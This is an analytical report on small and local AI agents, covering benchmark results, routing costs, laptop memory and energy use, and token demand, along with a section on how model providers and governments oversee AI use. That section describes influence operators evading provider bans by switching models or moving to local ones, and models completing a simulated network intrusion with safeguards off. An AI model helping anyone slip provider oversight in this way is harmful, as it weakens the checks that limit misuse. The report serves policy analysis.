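| xLAM-2-3b, trained for tool calls | 3 billion | 65.7% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 62.0% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 55.5% | 16.9% |
| xLAM-2-1b, trained for tool calls | 1 billion | 54.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 45.8% | 1.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.1 billion | 19.7% | 0% |
| TinyAgent-1.1B, trained for 16 tools | 1.1 billion | 19.7% | 0% |

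Among the general Qwen models, the overall score falls by about a quarter from the largest to the smallest, while the multi-turn score falls by 96 percent. Compounding errors could explain this difference, although the multi-turn tasks may also be harder in other ways. The last two models scored points only for correctly not making a call.

However, larger models are not always better. In *Agentic Performance at the Edge*, Wang and Woisetschläger (2026) gave open models 60 tasks from ITBench, a benchmark of IT work. In 25 tasks, the agent had to find the cause of an unexpected cloud bill, and in the other 35, the cause of a fault in a computer system. Each agent could take up to 12 steps, with one tool call per step, and they ran every model three times with the same instructions.

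Qwen's coding models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all reached the best score, 33.9 percent, so the extra parameters brought no benefit on these tasks. The smallest of the three took 1.45 seconds per task and the largest took 6.22. The tests ran on a powerful workstation accelerator, so a small device would take longer.

The type of task mattered more than the model's size. The best models found the cause of 56 to 63 percent of the unexpected bills but only about 6 to 10 percent of the system faults. Diagnosing those faults requires combining logs, alerts and information about how the machines are connected. Wang and Woisetschläger did not test a frontier model, though they note that much larger models usually lead the benchmark's public ranking. The three sizes of model may therefore have scored equally because all three were too weak for the harder tasks.

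The models also failed in different ways. About 90 percent of the Qwen models' failures were wrong answers at the end of an otherwise orderly run. On system faults, 65 percent of the failures of Microsoft's Phi models involved both making tool errors and reaching the step limit. A harness can detect the second kind of failure and pass the task to a stronger model, but it cannot easily recognise a wrong answer.

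### A large model plans and a small one reads

Another way to use a small model is to give it only the part of the work it does well. *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?* (Radovič, Canini and Pejović, 2026) first measured how well models of different sizes ran the whole agent loop in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps. Models below 2 billion parameters solved no tasks, and none below 5 billion solved more than 5.9 percent. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 reached 73 percent. Its weights take about 6 GB of memory at 4 bits, not counting the memory needed for context.

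They then divided the work between a large model in the cloud and a small one on the user's device. The large model receives the user's request and writes a program, which runs on the device. When the program has to interpret text, it calls the small model with a single question.

In one task, a user wants to pay back a friend for groceries, and the amount is somewhere in their text messages. The program takes 17 steps. Sixteen are ordinary code, such as looking up the contact and sending the payment. The remaining step uses the small model to determine how much the user owes. If the program crashes, the large model receives the error message and writes a new version, up to a total of five.

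The table gives success rates on AppWorld's normal tasks, with a local model of 9 billion parameters.

| Large model | Program without a local model | Program with a local model | Large model runs every step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-coder-next | 33.3% | 38.7% | 59.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 42.3% | 52.4% | 57.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 45.8% | 60.7% | 81.0% |

The local model raised the success rate by 5 to 15 points on the normal tasks and by 2 to 5 points on a harder set. Part of the gain may come from the longer instructions that the large model received, since one planner also improved slightly on tasks where its programs never called the local model. On the normal tasks, the success rate with this division of labour was still 5 to 21 points lower than when the large model saw every result.

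With Qwen 3.5 122B as the planner, the 9-billion-parameter model on the device processed between a tenth and a hundredth as many input tokens as when it ran the whole loop itself, and the success rate was 52.4 percent instead of 45.2. The median length of its longest context was 3,700 tokens instead of 12,000. Radovič and colleagues counted tokens but did not measure energy or time on a real device.

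A local model with 2 billion parameters did about as well as one with 9 billion for all three planners. Even a 0.8-billion-parameter model, which could not complete any task alone, raised the success rate with Qwen 3.6 27B from 45.8 to 52.4 percent. These results support the claim that small models can handle narrow calls, but not the claim that they can run a general agent.

None of the planners was a frontier model. Quantized to 4 bits, the best of them needs about 13.5 GB for its weights and would fit on a 24 GB graphics card. Someone with such a card could run the whole loop on that model at home, with a higher success rate than any of the divided systems achieved.

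### Distillation and training for tool calls

*Distillation* trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The large model answers many questions or carries out many tasks, and the small model learns to produce the same text, often including the reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of its much larger R1. According to Epoch AI, this model correctly answered 62 percent of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, compared with 47 percent for the version Qwen itself had tuned four months earlier. GPQA tests single answers, so the gain may not carry over to long agent tasks.

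The training examples for tool calls are requests paired with correct calls, or whole records of successful tasks. A common method, LoRA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. Sharma and Mehta suggest training a separate adapter for each group of tasks on 10,000 to 50,000 records. One copy of the model can then serve several purposes with different adapters.

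*TinyLLM* shows that such training helps but has limits. The 3-billion-parameter xLAM, trained for tool use, scored 20 points higher than the larger, general-purpose Qwen3-4B on multi-turn tasks. But the 1-billion-parameter xLAM scored half as much as Qwen3-1.7B, so training did not make up for its smaller size. Haque and colleagues also fine-tuned models themselves and found their first results "not particularly impressive".

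A specialised model may be useless outside its speciality. Radovič and colleagues cite earlier work in which TinyAgent models were competitive with GPT-4 Turbo when using the 16 tools they were trained for. On the more general tests in *TinyLLM*, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyAgent failed at almost everything, perhaps partly because the benchmark's format was unfamiliar. TinyAgent's developers would also have to create new training data whenever they added a tool.

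*Constrained decoding* prevents some errors without training. The server lets the model choose only tokens that fit the tool's schema, so every finished call has the correct format. The model can still enter the wrong customer number in the correct field. Sharma and Mehta estimate that small models with such safeguards reduce the cost of common agent calls 10- to 30-fold, but their table illustrating this contains placeholder values for readers to replace with their own measurements.

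### Routing between models

A *router* selects which model handles a call. It may predict from the request whether a small model will be good enough, or it may use a cascade, which sends the request to the small model first and then to the large one if the answer fails a check.

A cascade saves much less than the difference in price between the models. Suppose the small model costs a twentieth as much per call, the check is free and always right, and all calls are equally long. If the small model handles 60 percent of calls, the total cost is 45 percent of the original: 5 percent for trying the small model on every call and 40 percent for the calls that the large model has to answer. Even if the small model were free, the saving could not exceed the share of calls it handles. Belcak and colleagues estimate that share at 40 to 70 percent for their three agents, which gives a saving of 35 to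 65 percent at the assumed price.

Published measurements roughly agree with this. Wang and Woisetschläger cite two routing systems, RouteLLM and MESS+, that each cut costs by about half, and RouteLLM did so without losing quality. Sharma and Mehta cite a saving of about 98 percent for FrugalGPT, a cascade that came close to the best model's accuracy. Cheap models must have handled nearly all the requests to save that much.

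A good router could send many ordinary chat requests to local models. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 local models with frontier models. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center*, reports that the best local model did at least as well as a frontier model on 23.2 percent of chat and reasoning queries in 2023 and 71.3 percent in 2025. Always choosing the most suitable local model would raise the 2025 figure to 89 percent. But these were single queries, and an agent that depends on 50 good answers in a row needs a much higher rate.

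Agents also lose part of the saving because two models can't share a KV cache. At Opus prices, a median step in Zhu and colleagues' logs costs about $0.07, most of it for 119,000 cached tokens. A model at a twentieth of the price would have to process that context from scratch the first time, so its first step would cost $0.03, a saving of 56 percent instead of 95. Later steps would cost less than half a cent. If the large model's cache has expired by the time the harness switches back to it, reprocessing the context costs about $0.60, which cancels the savings from roughly eight steps. Giving the small model a separate subtask with a short context is therefore better than switching models from step to step.

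### How soon small and open models catch up

Small models improve quickly, so a test from 2025 may underestimate what current ones can do. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Qwen3 30B, released in July 2025, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. OpenAI's o1, released almost eight months earlier, had scored 52.

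In late 2026, this was still Epoch AI's latest estimate for consumer hardware, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Many of the models it compared have around 30 billion parameters, too many for most phones and ordinary laptops.

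More recent results suggest that progress on fixed hardware has continued. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that fits on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. Its score on the same index rose from 10 in May 2024 to about 47 in May 2026. This is a large gain without new hardware, but it doesn't mean the models became 4.7 times as capable, because the index has no natural unit.

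The lag is shorter if open-weight models of any size are counted. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each model's weights became public with the date a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. On 3 December, when it was still the best open model, 93 days had passed since a proprietary model first reached its score. For the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, the figure was 177 days.

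These gaps show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. Companies may also have had stronger unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI estimated that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. It later estimated a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The shorter estimates may therefore be partly due to developers training their models for well-known tests.

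Some open-weight models are too large to run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs several data-centre accelerators, so the lag of about three months that Raschka measured applies to companies with a suitable server. Epoch AI measured a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on a gaming card. Neither lag matters for an agent with a fixed, narrow job once a small model can do that job reliably. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) similarly forecasts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation work.

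Smaller models may also need more tokens to match larger ones. Tunguz reports that Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point more than GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. He explains that a small model has memorised less and has to reason more to reach the same answer. On a laptop whose memory delivers 100 GB per second, a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits can produce at most about seven tokens per second, so 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a command would take at least four and a half minutes.

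## Where agents run as their requirements fall

As capable models get smaller, more of an agent can run on its owner's laptop or phone instead of in a data centre, though the models behind the best-known agents of 2026 still run in the cloud.

### Cloud, mixed and local agents

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Where the harness and tools run | Examples from 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud agent | Data centre | Data centre | OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse, ChatGPT Work on the web |
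| Mixed agent | Data centre | Owner's machine | Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw with a remote model |
| Local agent | Owner's machine | Owner's machine | An open-weight Qwen model with an open-source harness on a laptop |

Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September, run on its GPT-6 Astra model, and each has its own cloud computer, which the owner can open to watch it work (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). With permission, a Dot can also work directly on its owner's laptop. Muse has a dedicated cloud computer too.

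The cloud computer may be better than the user's own. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* found that ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, gives each Pro subscriber an isolated machine with 8 processors, 20 GB of memory and a 64 GB disk.

ChatGPT Work can also be a mixed agent. OpenAI says that the desktop app can use local files, and that these files and the app's conversations stay on the user's computer (quoted in Willison, 2026). But the model runs on OpenAI's servers, so any text it processes still has to be sent there.

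OpenClaw is only partly a local agent, though people often call it one. *AI agents can now use your computer* describes it as a free, open-source program that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, but the model it uses is often remote. Smith reports in *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?* that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, counted 154 billion tokens from OpenClaw on one day in May 2026, and 629 billion from a similar agent called Hermes. The count excludes anyone who runs OpenClaw with a model at home.

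In *AgentStop*, Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) ran a local agent on an Apple laptop, using Qwen models and open-source software. The agent still sent its web searches to an online search engine.

### A memory budget for a local agent

Suppose a local agent uses Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits with a context of 32,768 tokens. The first two figures in the table come from the formulas for weights and cache. The figures for the memory store and tools are typical values from earlier sections, and those for the operating system and working space are assumptions.

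| Part | Memory |
| --- | --- |
| Model weights at 4 bits | 4.0 GB |
| KV cache for 32,768 tokens at 16 bits | 4.3 GB |
| Operating system and open applications | 4.0 GB |
| Tools, at the median sandbox's peak | 0.8 GB |
| Harness and working space for the model | 0.5 GB |
| Memory store and a small embedding model | 0.1 GB |
| Total | 13.7 GB |

A laptop with 16 GB of memory can hold this agent if the tools stay small. A phone with 12 GB could hold the same model with about 8,000 tokens of context. The cache for that context takes 1.1 GB, and the phone's operating system would have to let one app use enough memory for both the model and the cache. An 8 GB laptop would need a smaller model and a shorter context.

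The next table shows how fast such an agent could generate text if memory bandwidth were the only limit. The phone and ordinary laptop are illustrative. The third row uses the published bandwidth of Apple's M1 Max, the chip in Pham and colleagues' laptop.

| Device | Memory bandwidth | Tokens per second, short context | Tokens per second, full context | 300-token command, full context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
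| Phone, 8,000-token context | 50 GB/s | 12 | 10 | 30 seconds |
| Ordinary laptop, 32,768 tokens | 100 GB/s | 25 | 12 | 25 seconds |
| M1 Max laptop, 32,768 tokens | 400 GB/s | 100 | 48 | 6 seconds |

A coding agent that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,800 per step fills the 32,768-token context after about 13 steps. A harness that uses fewer tokens can run for more steps. Pham and colleagues' coding agent had only one tool, a command line, and its average attempt used 22,700 input and 7,400 output tokens, which would just fit.

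A small mixture-of-experts model is a good choice for a laptop with more memory. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion per token. Quantized to 4 bits, it needs a device with at least 24 GB of memory, but it reads about 1.5 GB of weights per token, compared with 4 GB for Llama-3.1-8B.

The performance of such agents varies greatly with the task and the model. Pham and colleagues tested two models with web search on questions they could not answer from memory. On SimpleQA, where one document contains the answer, the 30-billion-parameter model got 86 percent right and the 1.7-billion-parameter model 73 percent. On FRAMES, which requires combining several documents, they got 62 and 21 percent. A coding version of the larger model solved only 18.8 percent of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

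These models date from 2025, and newer ones of similar size can be much better. Fortuna and colleagues gave agents 24 faults to repair in small clusters of servers. Qwen2.5-7B fixed 9.2 percent of them, and the newer Qwen3.5-9B fixed 61.7 percent. Rounded to 4 bits each, the newer model's weights would take about 4.5 GB, though the rounding might lower its score.

### Energy and heat on a laptop

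Pham and colleagues measured the electricity that the laptop's processors used during each task. An average coding attempt took about eight minutes and used 2.7 Wh. In one ten-minute run, the graphics processor repeatedly drew more than 40 watts and reached nearly 95°C. Power draw was highest during prefill, while decode drew less but lasted longer.

Failed coding attempts used 3.0 Wh on average and successful ones 1.5 Wh. Since four out of five attempts failed, about 90 percent of the energy went into failures, and each solved problem took 14.4 Wh, counting the failed attempts. A 100 Wh laptop battery would last for about seven solved problems, even with the screen off.

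A phone's battery is much smaller. Pham and colleagues cite measurements in which a 2-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 14 Pro used about 0.1 percent of the battery per 100 output tokens. At that rate, the 7,400 output tokens of an average coding attempt would use about 7 percent of the battery, not counting the input. A larger model would use more.

### Stopping hopeless runs early

To reduce this waste, Pham and colleagues built AgentStop, a small program that predicts whether a run will fail. A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and low probabilities suggest uncertainty. AgentStop uses the ten lowest probabilities at each step, the number of tokens written, and the overlap between one step and the next, which can reveal a loop. Decision trees trained on earlier runs with known outcomes turn these numbers into an estimate of the run's chance of success. Each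 prediction uses very little energy, less than 0.01 milliwatt-hours.

On the coding tasks, a check after the fifth step cut wasted energy by 18 to 19 percent while losing less than 5 percent of the successful runs. It cut waste by just over 20 percent on FRAMES and about 25 percent on SimpleQA, with similar losses. These figures count the energy of wrongly stopped runs as waste, so they already include part of the harm from stopping them. The energy per solved problem on the coding tasks would fall by roughly an eighth.

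The predictions were only moderately accurate. Given one successful and one failed run, AgentStop ranked them correctly 60 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model it did no better than guessing, perhaps because a weak model's probabilities are a poor guide to whether it is right. The researchers trained a separate predictor for each combination of agent, task type and step, and did not test whether a predictor works on other tasks.

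A simple step limit also helps. No coding run succeeded after step 60, although the harness allowed 100 steps. Pham and colleagues excluded everything after step 60 when they calculated AgentStop's savings, so a user who adopted both measures would save more than they reported.

### Dividing an agent between device and cloud

An owner can also divide the work between machines, for example by using a large model in the cloud to plan and a small one on the phone to read private messages. When engineers divide ordinary software across a network, they weigh the computing saved on one machine against the energy needed to send data to another. Fortuna and colleagues conclude that for agents that exchange text, sending data takes so little energy that memory is the main constraint instead.

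What the agents send to each other matters more than how they send it. For a team of four agents over three rounds, Fortuna and colleagues compared four ways to hand over the work:

| What one agent sends to the next | Data per session |
| --- | --- |
| Only the new text | 0.051 megabits |
| A running summary | 0.079 megabits |
| The whole transcript | 0.33 megabits |
| The KV cache | 18,900 megabits |

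Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, sending the transcript takes about three milliseconds and sending the cache takes more than three minutes. Over a mobile network, sending the cache takes about 20 times as much energy as the computing. An agent that changes machines should therefore send text and let the new machine process it again.

Processing a long context is quick in a data centre but slow on a laptop. A laptop chip that does 10 trillion operations per second needs at least 81 seconds to process 32,768 tokens with Llama-3.1-8B. This delay is another reason to give each machine its own subtask instead of switching between machines from step to step.

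Adding agents just because the network makes it possible brings little benefit. In the server-repair tests, only one of five team designs did better than a single Qwen3.5-9B agent. It scored 64.6 percent, compared with 61.7 percent for the single agent, and used 2.9 times as much energy.

### Local or cloud

A local agent costs almost nothing to run. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an average coding attempt on Pham and colleagues' laptop costs about a twentieth of a cent, compared with about $1 for a coding task in the cloud. The main expense is the device, and the agent also takes up the owner's time. If someone pays an extra $1,000 for a laptop with enough memory, they recover the money once the local agent has solved 1,000 problems that a cloud agent would have solved for $1 each. At a success rate of 18.8 percent, that takes about 5,300 attempts and 730 hours. A local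 agent pays off much sooner on frequent, simple tasks that it nearly always gets right.

Privacy is a stronger reason to run an agent locally, because source code and private messages stay on the device unless a tool sends them elsewhere. But a cloud agent can be kept away from the passwords, cookies and open tabs on the user's computer, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* points out about that browser. A local agent needs a good sandbox for similar protection.

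Local agents can work offline if their tools can. Pham and colleagues' coding agent had no internet access, but their question-answering agent needed it for every search.

Cloud services also fail more often than one might expect. In spring 2026, Anthropic's status page showed that its API had been available 99.26 percent of the time over 30 days, according to Alderson in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* That is more than five hours of outage. However, a cloud agent keeps running when its owner's laptop is switched off or out of battery, which would stop an agent running on the laptop.

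Even with batching, a busy server has only a small energy advantage over the laptop. For the tokens of an average coding attempt, the SIMPLE law gives about 1.2 Wh for Llama-3.1-8B on a busy H100, or 1.8 to 2.6 Wh with the rest of the server and the cooling. The laptop's processors used 2.7 Wh. The advantage is small because requests in a batch share the reading of weights but not of KV caches. It would probably be larger if the server ran the laptop's model, which uses fewer parameters per token. A server working for only one user would use more energy than the laptop, about 7 Wh for the accelerator alone at Fortuna and colleagues' rates.

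### Price per token and total use

Agents that need less computing could reduce total demand for it, or people could use them so much more that demand rises. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the second effect in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

Tunguz estimates in *The AI Colander* that the price of a given level of ability is falling roughly tenfold a year on several kinds of benchmark. The newest models have not become cheaper, so the savings go to people who are content with the abilities of last year's models. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5, according to KNTS in *GPT-6 Astra brings faster computer use and searchable context to ChatGPT*.

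In August 2026, agents on OpenRouter used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans 1.4 trillion. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* (2026) traces the comparison to charts by Peter Walker in a newsletter of the investment firm a16z, dated 21 August. Some accounts describe the two figures as weekly totals, but they are almost certainly daily averages over a week. Their sum, 8.7 trillion, is far below the total of about 28 trillion tokens a week that OpenRouter already expected to process in June, according to SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*. At 8.7 trillion a day, a 30-day month comes to 261 trillion, close to the later total of about 250 trillion a month in Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*.

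The difference in cost is smaller than the five-to-one ratio of tokens, because more than 85 percent of the agents' tokens came from the cache. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as an uncached one, the agents' 7.3 trillion tokens cost about as much as 1.7 trillion uncached ones. That is 1.2 times the cost of the human tokens if none of those came from the cache, or 2.2 times if half of them did.

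OpenRouter processed just over a trillion tokens a day in late 2025, according to a16z's *State of AI*, so its volume grew about eightfold in less than a year. Agents' use grew about fourteenfold between February and August. Meanwhile, OpenRouter's income per token fell by about 60 percent as customers moved to cheaper models. The company charges a flat fee of about 5 percent, so its income roughly follows what customers spend. That income was growing by 29 percent a month, which means customers were spending more in total even though they paid less per token.

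This fits Jevons' argument but does not prove it. Agents also became more capable during those months, which would have raised demand at any price, and some customers may have moved to OpenRouter from other services. The company estimates that it handles only about 1 percent of the world's inference.

Some of the new uses make sense only when tokens are cheap. When a Dot has no task, it searches its owner's connected apps for ways to help. Meta doesn't charge for most of what people do with Muse.

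### Demand and the supply of chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce. The calculation covers Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 accelerators sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. It assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Epoch AI modelled prefill and decode with batching and speculative decoding, then adjusted the results to match 111 real tests.

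| Input tokens per request, with 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second, all these chips |
| --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Increasing a request's input 16-fold reduces the output 40-fold. The longest requests resemble those of coding agents, but the estimate for them is probably too low, because Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange with no earlier cache to reuse.

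Epoch AI estimated demand from reports of how many tokens engineers at Apple and Meta consume. If every software engineer who uses AI daily consumed tokens at the same rate, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Supply for a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that demand grows roughly tenfold. At those rates and with 25,000-token requests, demand from engineers alone would exceed the supply from these chips after about five months at the high estimate, or three years at the low one.

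The tenfold figure is uncertain. Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025, according to a16z's *Jevons or Bust*. Epoch AI cites a rate of 1.2 billion per second a year later, or about 3.2 quadrillion a month, which is between six and seven times as many. Developers' traffic to OpenAI's models grew faster. Ojha's *The Compute Crunch* reports that it rose from about 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute in five months, equivalent to ninefold growth a year. Both rates exceed the growth in supply, but token counts combine small and large models, so they don't show how much computing the extra tokens need.

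The shortage was already visible in 2026. Anthropic lowered its users' quotas at peak hours, and Ojha reports that prices for Nvidia's newest accelerators rose 48 percent in about two months. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) still said that demand for AI chips exceeded supply.

Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, considers the shortage of early 2026 temporary. He points out that a trillion dollars or more of new data centres is on the way, and that the shortage came mostly from software development, a fairly small field. But he adds that a similar success with hundreds of millions of consumers would overwhelm today's infrastructure at any price.

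Epoch AI expects that during a shortage, large models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller ones. Some of those smaller models could run on devices that people already own, which would reduce the load on data centres. This would help most with searches and other simple tasks, and less with difficult coding. Difficult coding drives much of the demand, and Pham and colleagues' local agent failed at it four times out of five.

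## Oversight through model providers and computing power

As long as a capable agent needs a data centre, the companies that run its model and the governments that regulate those companies can see some of what it does and can stop it. Each check works because the user lacks a resource that the agent needs.

| Check | Information it uses | Who acts | What the user lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
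| Reading requests | The full context of every call | Model provider | A machine that can run the model |
| Identifying customers | Account, payment and location | Model provider | A machine that can run the model |
| Limiting use | The content and number of requests | Model provider | A machine that can run the model |
| Banning accounts | Patterns over many requests | Model provider | A machine that can run an equally good model |
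| Withholding a model | Tests of what the model can do | Model provider | The model's weights |
| Regulating developers | Operations used in training | Government | Enough computing power to train a model |
| Controlling chips | Sales and exports of accelerators | Government | Accelerators |
| Controlling cloud access | Who rents accelerators, and how many | Government and cloud companies | Accelerators of their own |

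### What a provider sees

Every call to a cloud model includes the whole history, so the provider receives the files and command outputs the agent has read, as well as the user's instructions.

Model providers can learn a lot about how their models are misused even from ordinary chats. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Their operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social media platforms. They also had it polish their internal work reports, which revealed how they tried to keep the operation secret.

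A provider can also refuse a request. In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). The same user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about other covert operations. OpenAI inferred from these reports that there was a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

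If the provider finds such a pattern, it can ban the accounts. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). In October, it announced bans on accounts behind further Russian and Iranian campaigns.

A ban removes an operator's access to one company's models, but the operator can open new accounts or use another company's models. OpenAI wrote about a Russian operation called Stop News in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reported that the company had banned another set of the operation's accounts, and that the operators had made videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that operators may use different models at different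 stages of their work, so that each provider sees only part of the operation.

Providers' bans will probably stop working first against influence operations, because a model running on a laptop can easily write short social media posts. An operator who switches to such a model gives up some quality but no longer sends work reports to a provider.

Limits on use work best against large operations, because an account that suddenly runs a thousand agents is easier to notice than one that runs a single agent, as any developer might. Providers may also have difficulty identifying customers who buy access through a reseller.

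### Withholding a model

In April 2026, Anthropic cited the hacking ability of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. The same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

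Withholding a model is more thorough than banning users, because people without access have no account to misuse. It works only while the weights stay secret and no one else offers a similar model. In November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards, though it rated the model "Critical" for hacking ability, the same rating as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI kept the weights, so it now controls public users by limiting how they can use the model.

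### The cost of a capable attack

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) tested OpenAI's models on the institute's hardest simulated company network. The institute spent five months building the network with a security firm and did not deliberately include a way to break in. The figures below are the institute's, as reported in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

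| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. An attack on a well-defended company would probably cost more, but many criminal groups could afford even $16,800.

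The cost of running the agent is therefore a weak barrier to attackers. The main obstacle is that OpenAI has the weights and runs the model with safeguards. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, the lag Epoch AI estimated, an open-weight model could match this result around mid-2027.

An open model that capable might still be too large for a laptop. Suppose it needs eight data-centre accelerators, about the minimum for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and works for 15.4 hours. If each accelerator rents for $4 an hour, the attack would cost about $490. The attacker would no longer need a model provider, but would need a cloud company or an expensive server.

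### Which models the law covers

Governments regulate AI developers mainly by the number of operations used to train their models. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and it used to be a fair guide to a model's abilities. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws that regulate developers this way, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

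The California entry in the table follows the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The other entries follow Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* and Third Way's *What are frontier AI models*.

| Law | Training operations | Other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Strictest duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
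| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Amendments of March 2026 adopted California's wording and dropped a clause on distilled models |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Matches California's threshold |
| European Union, AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Developers can argue that their model is less capable; the Commission can add smaller models |

California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computing a model uses once in service. For each model above the threshold, the developer must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law sets no standard that models must meet. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, it only requires developers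 to explain whether and how they manage such risks.

### Capable models below the threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

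Under California's law, training a single model above the threshold makes a company a "frontier developer", but the duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents apply only to models above it. Anthropic could therefore be regulated while most of its new models fell outside those rules. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations.

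The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, probably falls below California's threshold too. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, two to process the token and four to adjust the parameter. With 104 billion parameters in use, K3.1 Pro would cross the European threshold after 16 trillion tokens and California's after 160 trillion. Developers of open models have typically reported training on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, so K3.1 Pro probably counts as a high-risk model in Europe but not in California, unless its reinforcement learning was exceptionally long.

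McCandlish concludes that the threshold should be lower. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers since June, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

A lower threshold would also cover more companies. David Sacks, a technology investor, objected in October that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Even the higher threshold will cover more models over time. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models while missing some of the most capable ones.

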